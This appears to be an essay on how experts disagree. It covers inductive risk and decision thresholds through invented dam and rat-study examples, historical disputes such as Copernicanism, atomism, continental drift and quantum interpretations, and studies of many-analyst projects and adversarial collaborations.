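Fogelin says that deep disagreements need not be common, and he offers no estimate. Any count would depend on the definition, and *Folk and theoretical concepts of deep disagreements* finds two in Fogelin's paper: a clash between particular framework propositions and a clash between whole systems of them. Experts in one field may fairly often differ over a single basic assumption, but they can hardly differ over a whole system while reading the same journals and using the same instruments.

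*The Problem of Deep Disagreement* adopts a definition from Lynch that is easier to apply. A disagreement is deep when the parties disagree about both the facts and the best way to get evidence of them, and can't settle the question of method without relying on something in dispute. The engineers' disagreement about the bridge scanner isn't deep by this definition, because they can test the scanner on steel whose condition they know. The doctors' disagreement isn't deep either, because they can look up their old cases. The dispute between the Aristotelians and the Galileans comes much closer to meeting the definition.

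Disputes about epistemic values may also be less fundamental than they look. *Epistemic Virtues* argues that values such as simplicity are convenient stand-ins for the background facts that really support an inference. If so, two experts who disagree about how much simplicity should count can each say what they believe about the subject that bears on whether simple theories are likely to succeed in it, and then investigate those beliefs.

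Deep disagreements between experts in the same field are therefore probably uncommon. They seem more likely when a question falls between fields with different methods, or when there are no past cases for comparing the methods. But Fogelin adds in a note that deep disagreements can also arise from different scales of preference. Experts have no special reason to agree about those, because their training teaches them how to detect a danger but not how much to give up to avoid it.

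### How bad a mistake would be

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid preferences of this kind, though many scientists would say such preferences have no place in their work. His argument concerns scientific method itself. He didn't rely on the familiar points that scientists choose which problems to study and have human feelings, since critics could reply that neither is part of the method. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so she has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

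In Rudner's example, we would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously put the question in that form.

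An ordinary statistical test involves the same choice. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% significance level still reports one about one time in twenty. At the 1% level, it gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. There is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, according to a textbook Rudner quotes.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if scientists can't accept hypotheses without making value judgements, then perhaps they shouldn't accept hypotheses. They should instead report how probable each hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. This might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which will get the vaccine. A scientific law bears on so many different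 decisions that it has no single cost of error. Jeffrey did not claim that his position was fully satisfactory.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 95% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 95%, so the problem returns. This argument has a gap, because a person can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a statement about her own confidence. But a scientist who publishes the figure does have to decide that her data and calculations are good enough to publish. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. *Epistemic Virtues* denies that Rudner established his conclusion.

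### Judgements made before there is a probability to report

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if scientists can reach the probability without weighing the consequences of error. Heather Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that they often can't. Using studies of dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, she showed how the consequences of error bear on the choice of method, the description of the data and the interpretation of the results.

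In a hypothetical example, researchers give a chemical to 50 rats and leave another 50 unexposed. A pathologist then sorts slides of their livers into those with tumours and those without, but some slides are borderline.

| | Clear tumours | Borderline slides | Rate if borderline slides don't count | Rate if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 exposed rats | 8 | 6 | 16% | 28% |
| 50 unexposed rats | 4 | 1 | 8% | 10% |

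If the borderline slides count as tumours, the difference between the groups is 18 percentage points, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If they don't, the difference is 8 points and not significant. A pathologist has a reason to count them if mainly afraid of missing a carcinogen, and a reason not to if mainly afraid of banning a harmless chemical. Neither choice is a mistake if the agreed criteria don't settle how to classify those slides. A statistician who then calculates the probability that the chemical is dangerous is using data that already reflect the pathologist's choice.

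A defender of Jeffrey can rightly answer that the pathologist should report both counts, which would solve the problem if this were the only such choice. But ten choices with two options each give 1,024 possible analyses. Nobody could publish or read them all, so somebody has to choose which ones to present.

It doesn't follow that scientists should lean towards caution whenever they can. Suppose a regulator bans chemicals that are more than 5% likely to be dangerous, having chosen this low figure for fear of missing one. If the pathologist's own caution raises the estimate from 3% to 6%, the regulator will ban a chemical she would otherwise have allowed, because both of them have adjusted for the same fear. Jeffrey's advice is still worth following as far as possible, and when a scientist can't avoid a choice, she should say what she chose and why.

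### A threshold for acting

Once people have a probability, they can work out exactly how the costs of error should affect what they do. Let p be the credence that a danger is real. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss from failing to act when the danger is real, compared with what would have happened if they had acted. Not acting has an expected loss of pL. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, since the action is needless only if there is no danger. They should act when

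pL > (1 − p)C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives C − pC. Adding pC to both sides then gives p(C + L) > C, so they should act when

p > C/(C + L)

This is a simple case of what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the act with the higher expected value. It also gives the engineers' 5% threshold for closing their bridge, with C at 1 and L at 19. L is 19 rather than 20 because closing a cracked bridge still loses 1 of the 20 at stake.

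Now suppose that four members of a town council have to vote on strengthening an old dam. They agree that C is 1.

| Councillor | Credence that the dam will fail | L | Threshold | Expected loss if they do nothing | Expected cost of needless work | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 5% | 10 | 9.1% | 0.50 | 0.95 | Against |
| Frank | 5% | 100 | 1.0% | 5.00 | 0.95 | For |
| Grace | 2% | 100 | 1.0% | 2.00 | 0.98 | For |
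| Paul | 20% | 100 | 1.0% | 20.00 | 0.80 | For |

Helen and Frank agree on how likely the dam is to fail but vote differently, while Grace and Paul vote the same way even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### What persuasion would have to change

In a public meeting, Helen might say that there isn't enough evidence that the dam is unsafe, and Frank might say that there is plenty. If each first said that they put the chance that it is unsafe at 5%, they would see that they agree about the engineering and disagree about how much evidence is enough.

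Frank could win Helen's vote in several ways. He could look for new evidence, which wouldn't have to be strong. A crack that is twice as likely in a failing dam as in a sound one would raise her credence from 5% to 9.5%, just past her threshold. He could find a builder who would do the work for half the price, which would lower her threshold to below 5%. Or he could argue for a higher L. She wouldn't have to accept 100, because with a credence of 5% she would vote for the work as soon as she put L above 19.

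Whether Frank can prove anything about L depends on why he and Helen differ. Helen may think that most people in the valley would have time to leave, in which case a hydrologist can work out how fast the water would arrive. But she may simply care less than Frank does about the medieval village below the dam, which he thinks is irreplaceable, and no measurement will settle that. He can take her to see the village, or ask about her other votes. If she recently voted for an equally expensive flood wall to protect a similar village from a 2% risk, she was treating L as at least 49. She must then explain how the cases differ or admit that she has broken her own rule. This can turn part of a dispute about values into a search for a mistake, though she can answer that she now regrets the flood wall.

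Grace and Paul don't need persuasion to vote together. To raise Grace's estimate from 2% to 20%, Paul would need evidence about twelve times as likely if the dam is failing as if it is sound, and her vote would stay the same. They could follow Feldman and suspend judgement about which probability between 2% and 20% is right, because the whole range is above the 1.0% threshold. If L were 10, the threshold would be 9.1%, which is inside the range, and suspending judgement would not tell them how to vote.

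Their agreement covers only this proposal. If the council considered replacing the dam at a cost of 10, with L still at 100, the threshold would be 9.1%, and Paul would vote for it and Grace against. Their agreement also depends on the work being effective. If strengthening the dam would save it only half the time, L would fall to about 50 and the threshold would rise to about 2%, leaving Grace almost undecided. Paul would then do better to discuss with her how well the strengthening would work than how likely the dam is to fail.

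### When people distrust the probability

The rule needs a value for p, and some people think that certain questions don't have one. Jeffrey reports that the most influential statisticians of his day held that, for many sets of hypotheses, nobody can justify assigning probabilities. One alternative was Abraham Wald's "minimax" criterion, under which people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. If Helen followed it, she would vote to strengthen the dam even with L at 10, since the worst result of strengthening it is wasting 1 and the worst result of leaving it alone is losing 10. Frank could then win her vote by persuading her that the 5% figure was worthless.

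Jeffrey calls minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism. If Helen followed it, she would spend 9 to avoid a loss of 10, however unlikely the loss seemed. Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, minimax gives the same answer as the Bayes criterion with the least favourable prior. Someone who uses it to avoid choosing a prior therefore acts as if she had chosen a very pessimistic one.

The ordinary rule can lead to something similar when L is enormous. Jeffrey gives a playful example from Plato, in which Socrates argues that people should inquire even if they may never learn anything. If knowledge is worth 1,000 and wasted effort matters very little by comparison, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand. Jeffrey compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because the prize is so great. With L at a million and C at 1, the threshold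 is about one in a million, and hardly anyone can tell whether a credence should be just above or just below that. The parties would have to argue instead about whether L is that large, and whether acting might also carry a small chance of disaster, which would make C much larger than it looks.

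## How past scientific disputes were settled

The bridge and dam cases are invented, so we know exactly what each party thinks and why. In real disputes, historians have to reconstruct people's reasons from letters and books, but they know how the argument ended. In the four disputes below, the test usually called decisive came at very different points.

| Dispute | Early proposal | Test | When most specialists agreed |
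|---|---|---|---|
| Does the earth move? | Copernicus, 1543 | Small yearly shifts in the positions of stars, 1728 and 1838 | During the seventeenth century |
| Do atoms exist? | Dalton, 1808 | Perrin's measurements of floating grains, from 1908 | By about 1912 |
| Do continents move? | Wegener, 1912 | Magnetic stripes in the sea floor, 1966 | By the early 1970s |
| What does quantum mechanics describe? | Bohr and Heisenberg, 1927 | Experiments on pairs of particles, from 1972 | They still disagree |

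### The moving earth

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, Kuhn found that after Copernicus published his system, most astronomers accepted its mathematics but rejected or ignored its claim that the earth moves. They had some reason to treat the two separately. The historian Owen Gingerich explains in *Truth in Science* that universities taught astronomy as the calculation of positions and left the physical nature of the heavens to the philosophy professor.

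Astronomers who considered the physics had good reasons to think the earth stood still. Tycho Brahe, the leading observer of the later sixteenth century, admired Copernicus's mathematics but thought the earth too heavy and sluggish to move. If the earth spun, a stone thrown straight up should land far away. If it travelled round the sun, it was hard to explain how the moon stayed with it. The stars should also seem to shift a little during the year as we see them from opposite sides of the sun, but nobody could detect this effect, called parallax. Copernicus answered, correctly, that the stars were too far away for the shift to be seen, but nobody could check this at the time.

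Tycho tried to decide between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems by measuring the distance to Mars. Mars is always farther away than the sun in Ptolemy's system, but at its closest it is only about half the sun's distance in Copernicus's. In the 1580s Tycho looked for a slight difference in Mars's position between evening and morning, found none, and concluded that Copernicus was wrong. Two years later he corrected for the air's bending of light. Mars now seemed to come closer than the sun, so he rejected Ptolemy instead. Both results were worthless, because the real effect is too small to see with the naked eye, and his correction contained an error exactly as large as the effect he was looking for. He settled on a system of his own, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth.

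When Kepler and Galileo chose Copernicus's system in the 1590s, no clear observation supported their choice. Neither said exactly why he made it. Gingerich's reasonable guess is that they were attracted by the beauty of the arrangement, in which the planets are ordered by speed, and by the prospect of a new physics in which the sun drives them.

Galileo's telescope then removed some of the objections. In 1610 he found four moons that stay with Jupiter as it moves, so a moving earth could presumably keep its moon too. He also saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which was impossible if it always stayed between the earth and the sun, as Ptolemy claimed. For a time a defender of Ptolemy could reply that Venus absorbs sunlight and gives it out again. But *Historical Consolation for the Relativist* describes how that reply lost favour as telescopes improved and confidence grew that planets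 reflect light.

The phases of Venus fitted Tycho's system as well as Copernicus's. Cardinal Roberto Bellarmine, the leading Catholic theologian of the day, wrote in 1615 that showing that a moving earth accounts for the appearances is different from showing that the earth moves. He was right on that point of logic. Robert Hooke, an English experimenter, was still complaining in 1674 that nobody had found certain evidence either way. He thought that many people believed their tutors or enjoyed contradicting them, and that only a few had accepted the Copernican system for its harmony. He tried to measure a star's parallax and mistakenly believed he had succeeded.

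Newton's physics completed the change by explaining falling stones, the moon and the planets with the same laws. In 1728 James Bradley reported aberration, a yearly tilt in the direction of starlight caused by the earth's motion, much as rain seems to slant towards someone running. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel announced a convincing parallax of about a third of a second of arc, the width of a small coin seen from 13 kilometres away. Neither result changed many minds, because astronomers already believed that the earth moved. The Catholic Church had dropped Copernicus's book from its list of forbidden books in 1835, partly because of an earlier, false claim to have found parallax.

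Gingerich doubts that even the real parallax would have convinced Bellarmine, who could have replied that each star moves in its own tiny yearly circle. We find that reply absurd because we accept Newton's physics, under which nothing would make the stars move that way. This is what Kuhn meant by persuasion as a prelude to proof. But by then the persuasion was based on more than taste, because Newton's laws had given astronomers accurate answers to many other questions.

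### Atoms

By 1900 most chemists used atoms in their explanations, and many physicists believed in them too. One reason was that experiments in the 1860s had supported a strange prediction by James Clerk Maxwell. He had calculated that if a gas consists of flying molecules, its resistance to flow should not depend on its pressure.

Wilhelm Ostwald and Ernst Mach were not convinced that atoms were real. Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, wanted to build science on energy and thought chemists could do without atoms. Mach, a physicist and philosopher, held that science should describe how observations are related, and that atoms were at best a convenient picture. Either man could accept a formula that a believer in atoms had derived and still deny that it showed atoms were real.

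In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far a tiny grain suspended in water should wander if molecules keep knocking it about:

mean squared distance along a line = RTt / (3πηrN)

Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, t the time, η the viscosity of the water and r the radius of the grain. N is the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity of a substance. Everything except N can be measured, so somebody with a microscope and a clock could calculate N without seeing a molecule. A grain a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically move six or seven times its own width in a minute.

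Jean Perrin began a series of such measurements in Paris in 1908. He first counted grains of resin at different heights in water and found that their number roughly halved with every 0.03 millimetres of height, just as air thins with altitude. He calculated N from this rate. He later tracked individual grains to test Einstein's formula. By 1913 he could list thirteen ways of finding N, from sources as different as radioactivity and the blue of the sky, and all gave values between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. If there were no molecules, there would be no reason for these figures to agree.

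Ostwald conceded almost at once. In a new edition of his chemistry textbook in 1909, he wrote that experimenters had now proved that matter comes in separate particles, citing Perrin's work. Mach still refused in 1910, when he answered criticism from Max Planck by saying that if physicists were required to believe in atoms, he would rather not be counted as a physicist. A colleague later recalled Mach conceding the point after seeing flashes made by single particles, but Mach published no such concession before his death in 1916.

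Ostwald had complained of a lack of experimental evidence, so an experiment could resolve his objection. Mach objected to the kind of claim atomists made, and he could still regard the agreement Perrin found between thirteen numbers as a relation among observations.

### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that continents move sideways. He was trying to resolve a conflict that Oreskes describes in *Continental Drift*. Fossils on distant continents were so similar that the lands must once have been connected. But gravity measurements had shown that continents float on denser material, so a connecting continent could not simply have sunk to become ocean floor. Wegener concluded that the existing continents had once been joined and had since moved apart.

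Many American geologists called Wegener's case for continental drift bad science. They had learned to consider several hypotheses at once and stay close to the observations, and Wegener seemed to have started with a grand theory and then looked for support. Drift also conflicted with a model that two American surveyors, John Hayford and William Bowie, had used to predict small variations in gravity across the United States very accurately. They had assumed that the crust varies in density, whereas moving continents would squeeze the crust and make it vary in thickness. Geologists who used fossils to infer past climates disliked drift because it implied that a continent in the tropics need not have had tropical animals.

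Oreskes says the usual explanation for the rejection of continental drift, that nobody could say what moved the continents, is false. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating, and that this moving rock carries the continents along. Many geologists read him and thought he had found the cause, yet the opposition did not weaken. This is good evidence that something other than the missing cause kept American opposition going, although the missing cause may well have put people off at the start.

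*What kind of revolution occurred in geology* traces Wegener's early supporters almost exclusively to the Southern Hemisphere. Alexander du Toit, who published a long defence of drift in 1937, was South African. But Holmes was British, and Reginald Daly, the strongest American defender, taught at Harvard. Most of their American colleagues preferred a 1933 proposal that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain.

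Some scientists changed their minds in the 1950s, before the decisive test. British physicists found that old rocks had moved relative to the earth's magnetic poles. Either the poles or the continents could have moved, and at first they favoured the poles. But if only the poles had moved, rocks on every continent would record the same path. By the end of the decade, the paths recorded in India and Australia were found to differ, which pointed to moving continents. The American geologist Harry Hess, impressed by such results, revived Holmes's idea and proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards.

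Molten rock records the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time. If the sea floor spreads, it should therefore contain parallel stripes magnetised in opposite directions. Much of the data needed to check this already existed, because the United States Navy had been paying for surveys of the sea floor for military reasons. By 1966 scientists had found the predicted stripes, and geologists changed sides very quickly.

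The magnetic stripes on the seafloor persuaded geologists so quickly because both sides trusted the instruments and the rival theories gave no reason to expect such a pattern. Oreskes adds that American geologists' older commitments had weakened or disappeared between the 1920s and the 1960s, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the stripes. A geologist in 1930 who distrusted every grand theory might have treated them as a curiosity.

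### Quantum mechanics

Einstein and Niels Bohr largely agreed about what quantum mechanics predicts but disagreed about whether it leaves something out. Bohr and Werner Heisenberg held that a particle's properties are not fixed until someone measures them. Einstein thought the properties were there all along and that physics should describe them. For decades no experiment seemed able to decide between them. Most physicists followed Bohr or got on with their calculations. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* think Bohr's view became standard by historical accident.

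In 1964 John Bell showed that part of the dispute could be tested. A simple version of his argument uses pairs of photons, or particles of light, sent to two distant filters. Each filter can be set to one of three angles, 60 degrees apart, and each photon either passes or is blocked. When both filters are at the same angle, the two photons in a pair always do the same thing. On Einstein's view, the natural explanation is that they carry matching instructions for all three angles from the start, such as "pass, pass, block".

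The filters are then set at different angles, chosen at random. If the instructions are the same for all three angles, the photons match every time. If one instruction differs from the other two, they match for one of the three possible pairs of angles. So whatever the instructions, the photons should match at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that they match only a quarter of the time.

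Physicists have run experiments of this general kind since 1972, and the results agree with quantum mechanics. They rule out the world Einstein wanted, in which particles have definite properties before measurement and nothing distant can influence them. Einstein died in 1955 and Bohr in 1962, so neither heard the result.

A theory can still give particles definite properties if it allows them to influence each other at a distance, as the physicist David Bohm's does. Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel prize for experiments on entangled particles. At a 2025 meeting for the centenary of quantum mechanics, Zeilinger said that there is no quantum world, and Aspect disagreed.

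The journal Nature surveyed physicists that year about the interpretation they favoured. The most popular answers were:

| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Properties are not fixed until measurement | 36% |
| Epistemic | The theory describes knowledge, not the world itself | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch | 15% |
| Pilot wave (Bohm) | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
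| Spontaneous collapse | Spread-out states sometimes become definite by themselves | 4% |
| Relational | The theory describes relations between systems | 4% |

Nature e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers about the interpretation of quantum mechanics and got a little over 1,100 replies, so people who care about the question are probably overrepresented. Even so, only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The rest regarded it as adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Familiarity with the arguments doesn't seem to produce agreement. Only 20% of respondents who had worked on the foundations or philosophy of the subject chose the Copenhagen interpretation, and the others had no shared alternative. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes an earlier poll of 33 specialists that also found widely scattered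 opinions.

Waiting for the older physicists to retire is unlikely to help. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down Nature's results by career stage and found a mixture of views in every generation.

The interpretations make broadly the same predictions, so for most experiments the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and another century of successful results would not bring the physicists closer to agreement. Spontaneous-collapse theories are an exception because they change the basic equation slightly, so an experiment could in principle refute them. About 58% of the respondents thought that experiments will help to decide. The others may have to choose the oddity they mind least, a choice that Renato Renner, a physicist in Zurich, calls deeply emotional.

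### Whether opponents change their minds or die

Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents die came from his dispute with Ostwald's circle about heat and entropy, but it doesn't describe that dispute very well. By Planck's own rough account, physicists accepted his position in little more than ten years. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did much to win the argument, was fourteen years older than Planck.

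The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks Planck was wrong in general. He regards Priestley as an exception, since other chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within a few years of when it became workable. He also points out that plate tectonics went from speculation to the textbooks in about twelve years.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim in 1978 by tracking what British scientists wrote about evolution from the publication of Darwin's *Origin of Species* in 1859 until 1869. Hektoen International gives the number of scientists as 78 and reports that age made no difference. Among those who had accepted evolution by 1869, older scientists did so as quickly as younger ones, but the small minority who still had not accepted it were almost ten years older on average. Ten years is too short for a new generation to take over, so most of the change came from people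 revising their opinions. The study covers only scientists who put an opinion in writing. It also measures acceptance that species evolve, which was easier to accept than Darwin's explanation of how.

Peter Messeri's 1988 study of plate tectonics contradicts Planck more directly. He examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find when each began to assume in their work that continents move. Those who had done so by 1963, when the idea was still disreputable, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists became more likely than older ones to adopt the idea only after opinion began to shift in 1966. Messeri's explanation is that backing a disreputable theory can damage a career, and senior scientists have less to lose. However, there were few early adopters, and publications are only a rough guide to what scientists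 believe.

Some evidence supports Planck. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports that Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that early-career researchers were more likely to use them. But a researcher can try out a new idea without giving up an old one.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens when a leading scientist dies. From a list of 12,935 elite American life scientists, they took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. Using software that groups papers by subject, they identified 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had been working and matched them with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientist had lived.

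After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase made up for the loss. The new papers came mostly from people outside the field, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that the dead scientists had been blocking outsiders by controlling grants or journals, and think outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge them.

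This supports a weaker claim than Planck's, because it could have happened without anyone changing their mind or dying with a false belief. Outsiders who already had other ideas moved in and wrote correspondingly less in the fields they came from, so total output did not rise. The study covers ordinary research in the life sciences, where people agree on the basic theory, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying its results to fields organised differently. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

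Together, these studies suggest that most scientists can be persuaded within a decade or so once the evidence is strong, though an eminent person's presence may delay the work that produces such evidence.

### The cases people remember

People who backed Copernicus because they found his theory harmonious now look far-sighted, since the earth does move. But people have backed false theories for very similar reasons.

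In the nineteenth century, many geologists believed that the earth had begun hot and was shrinking as it cooled. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared mountains to the wrinkles on a drying apple. As Oreskes explains, in his version continents collapsed to become ocean floor, and old ocean floor became land. This also accounted for sea fossils on dry land and for the matching fossils of Africa, India and South America. The theory explained many seemingly unrelated facts with one simple cause, which is what people admired in Copernicus's theory.

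The theory that mountains formed as the earth cooled and shrank was wrong. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found rock layers so tightly folded that the earth would have had to shrink by an impossible amount to produce them. The gravity measurements that troubled Wegener showed that continents and ocean floors could not change places. Physicists then discovered that radioactivity produces heat inside the earth, so scientists could no longer assume that the earth had been steadily cooling.

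Historians seldom write about theories that persuaded many people before there was proof and then turned out to be wrong, so people who learn from famous cases will overrate early enthusiasm. Suppose that 100 theories win a following because they are elegant and explain a lot, and that 20 of them turn out to be right. If historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the 80 failures, their readers will conclude that such theories succeed 75% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

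The tests of Planck's claim have a similar weakness, since Darwin's theory and plate tectonics both won acceptance. A scientist who spent her career rejecting nine bad theories and one good one would appear in such a study only as someone who resisted the good one. The study of deaths partly avoids this problem because its fields were selected by who had died, not by whose ideas had succeeded. However, it measures success by citations, and a false idea can be cited many times.

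A fairer count would list every theory that was gaining supporters in the journals of a single year, then trace what happened to each. For geology in 1880, the theory that the earth was shrinking, which geologists later abandoned, would have been near the top of the list.

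## What studies of disagreeing researchers have measured

Historians usually study a scientific dispute after it has ended, and the disputes they remember are unrepresentative of scientific disputes in general. Other researchers have studied disagreement as it happens by giving many teams the same data, following opponents who design experiments together, and asking scientists what they believed before and after a result.

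### The same data, different results

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) collected 29 independent analyses of whether football referees punish darker-skinned players more harshly. No two used the same statistical model, and the estimated effects ranged from slightly negative to strongly positive. In a brain-imaging study, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same dataset. According to the review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the images in the same way, and these differences affected their conclusions.

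Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, looked much more closely at what the teams did. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from 31 mostly rich countries and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The researchers were experienced, and 83% had taught data analysis. Everyone who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

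Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half the estimates showed no significant effect. About a quarter indicated that immigration reduces support, and 17% that it increases support. Some teams drew separate conclusions for their two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said the data could not test it in 12.

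An invented example shows how two careful analysts can get opposite answers. In 1996, immigrants make up 5% of the population in country A and 15% in country B. In A, 60% of people support generous pensions, and in B, 70% do. By 2016, the immigrant share has risen by 5 percentage points in both countries, and support has fallen by 2 points in both. An analyst who compares the two countries finds that support is higher where there are more immigrants, while one who follows each country over time finds that support falls as the immigrant share rises. The first result may reflect some other difference between the countries, such as wealth, and the second some other change over the twenty years, such as a recession. The analysts start from different premises about which comparison is more likely to mislead.

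Breznau's group tried to explain the spread in results by the teams' choices. They identified 166 decisions, such as which survey questions to use and which countries to leave out, and analysed the 107 that at least three teams had made. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. The team members' expertise and opinions explained at most another 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

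The unexplained variation also came from the teams' decisions rather than from chance, because a team that reran its own code would get the same numbers. But the effect of one decision can depend on several others, and 71 teams are far too few to cover the possible combinations. Even when Breznau and colleagues generated 2,304 models by computer from known options, 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variation. Much of the variation therefore probably went unexplained because the method of explanation is limited.

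Some teams did make mistakes in the narrow sense of coding errors. The organisers reran everyone's code, and several results changed after they told teams about the errors. The teams could also revise their models and conclusions after seeing everyone else's results, but none did. Christensen would presumably want a team with an unusual answer to lose confidence in it. Perhaps some did, but saw no point in doing more work because their names were already on the paper.

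The sociologist Per Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected to the design because the teams were testing several hypotheses. They could combine different measures of immigration with six questions about policy, from jobs to housing. If immigration reduced support for unemployment benefits but didn't affect support for pensions, two conflicting results could both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for it, rather than find the best test. Engzell is right that a vague question produced part of the spread, but researchers outside the experiment work with equally vague questions.

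### Did the analysts find what they wanted to find?

Before the analysis began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 paper reports no significant link between these opinions and the results. Borjas and Breznau, who had also worked on the 2022 paper, reanalysed the same 1,253 models in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). They concluded that teams in favour of immigration tended to find more positive effects on support, and teams against it more negative ones.

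The raw averages hardly differ, at 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams on a standardised scale. The extremes differ more, with 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, the gap between the averages grew from 0.033 to 0.085 and became statistically significant.

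They also explained why the earlier analysis had found no effect. It had held the teams' modelling choices equal, which hides the effect of opinions if opinions work by influencing those choices. A study of smoking would have the same problem if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs. Five modelling choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but thought they rested on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had classified disciplines in a way that left four teams each alone in a category. The calculation compares teams within a category, so these four couldn't count for or against a link with opinions. All four contradicted the hypothesis, and once Auspurg and Brüderl reclassified them so that they counted, the link was no longer significant.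 A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes them as saying they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant positive link only in the original and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

For now, the link looks too fragile to rely on, because it seems to depend on how one classifies four teams. This isn't good evidence that opinions have no influence, because few teams opposed immigration and a moderate influence could easily have been missed. The exchange is also another case of competent people who have the same data, can reproduce each other's numbers, and still disagree.

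### When opponents design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test before anyone sees the result. An early one, published in 1988, tested whether people work harder towards goals they helped set. Miriam Erez had found that they do, and Gary Latham had found that it makes little difference. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared their procedures and ran new experiments together. Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had given people reasons for them. People who heard the reasons did about as well as people who had helped set the goal, so both researchers had been roughly right about their own experiments.

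For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of them. The survey asked whether either side had shifted its views. Ten people (about 34%) reported a change, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

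The reasons respondents gave are more informative than the percentages. One person who had changed their mind said a decision in their own team's analysis had partly caused its conflict with the existing model. People who had not changed their minds said the data supported them or the results were inconclusive. Some of those who gave complicated answers said the project had shown when each side's prediction holds. One respondent rejected the question, saying that scientists' priors are "not relevant for science". Another thought people seldom change their minds and only "open them a little wider".

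None of the 29 said that the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their view enough. If every project had produced a clear winner and both sides had judged it fairly, roughly half of the adversaries should have reported losing. Perhaps most of the results were mixed, as an arbiter of several collaborations thought. The arbiter also said that both sides had probably been exaggerating beforehand. Or perhaps the losers didn't answer, or didn't see themselves as losers. We can't tell which from the survey, because it relies on people's own accounts and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, nine of them with reservations, and most thought the work was better than their other research.

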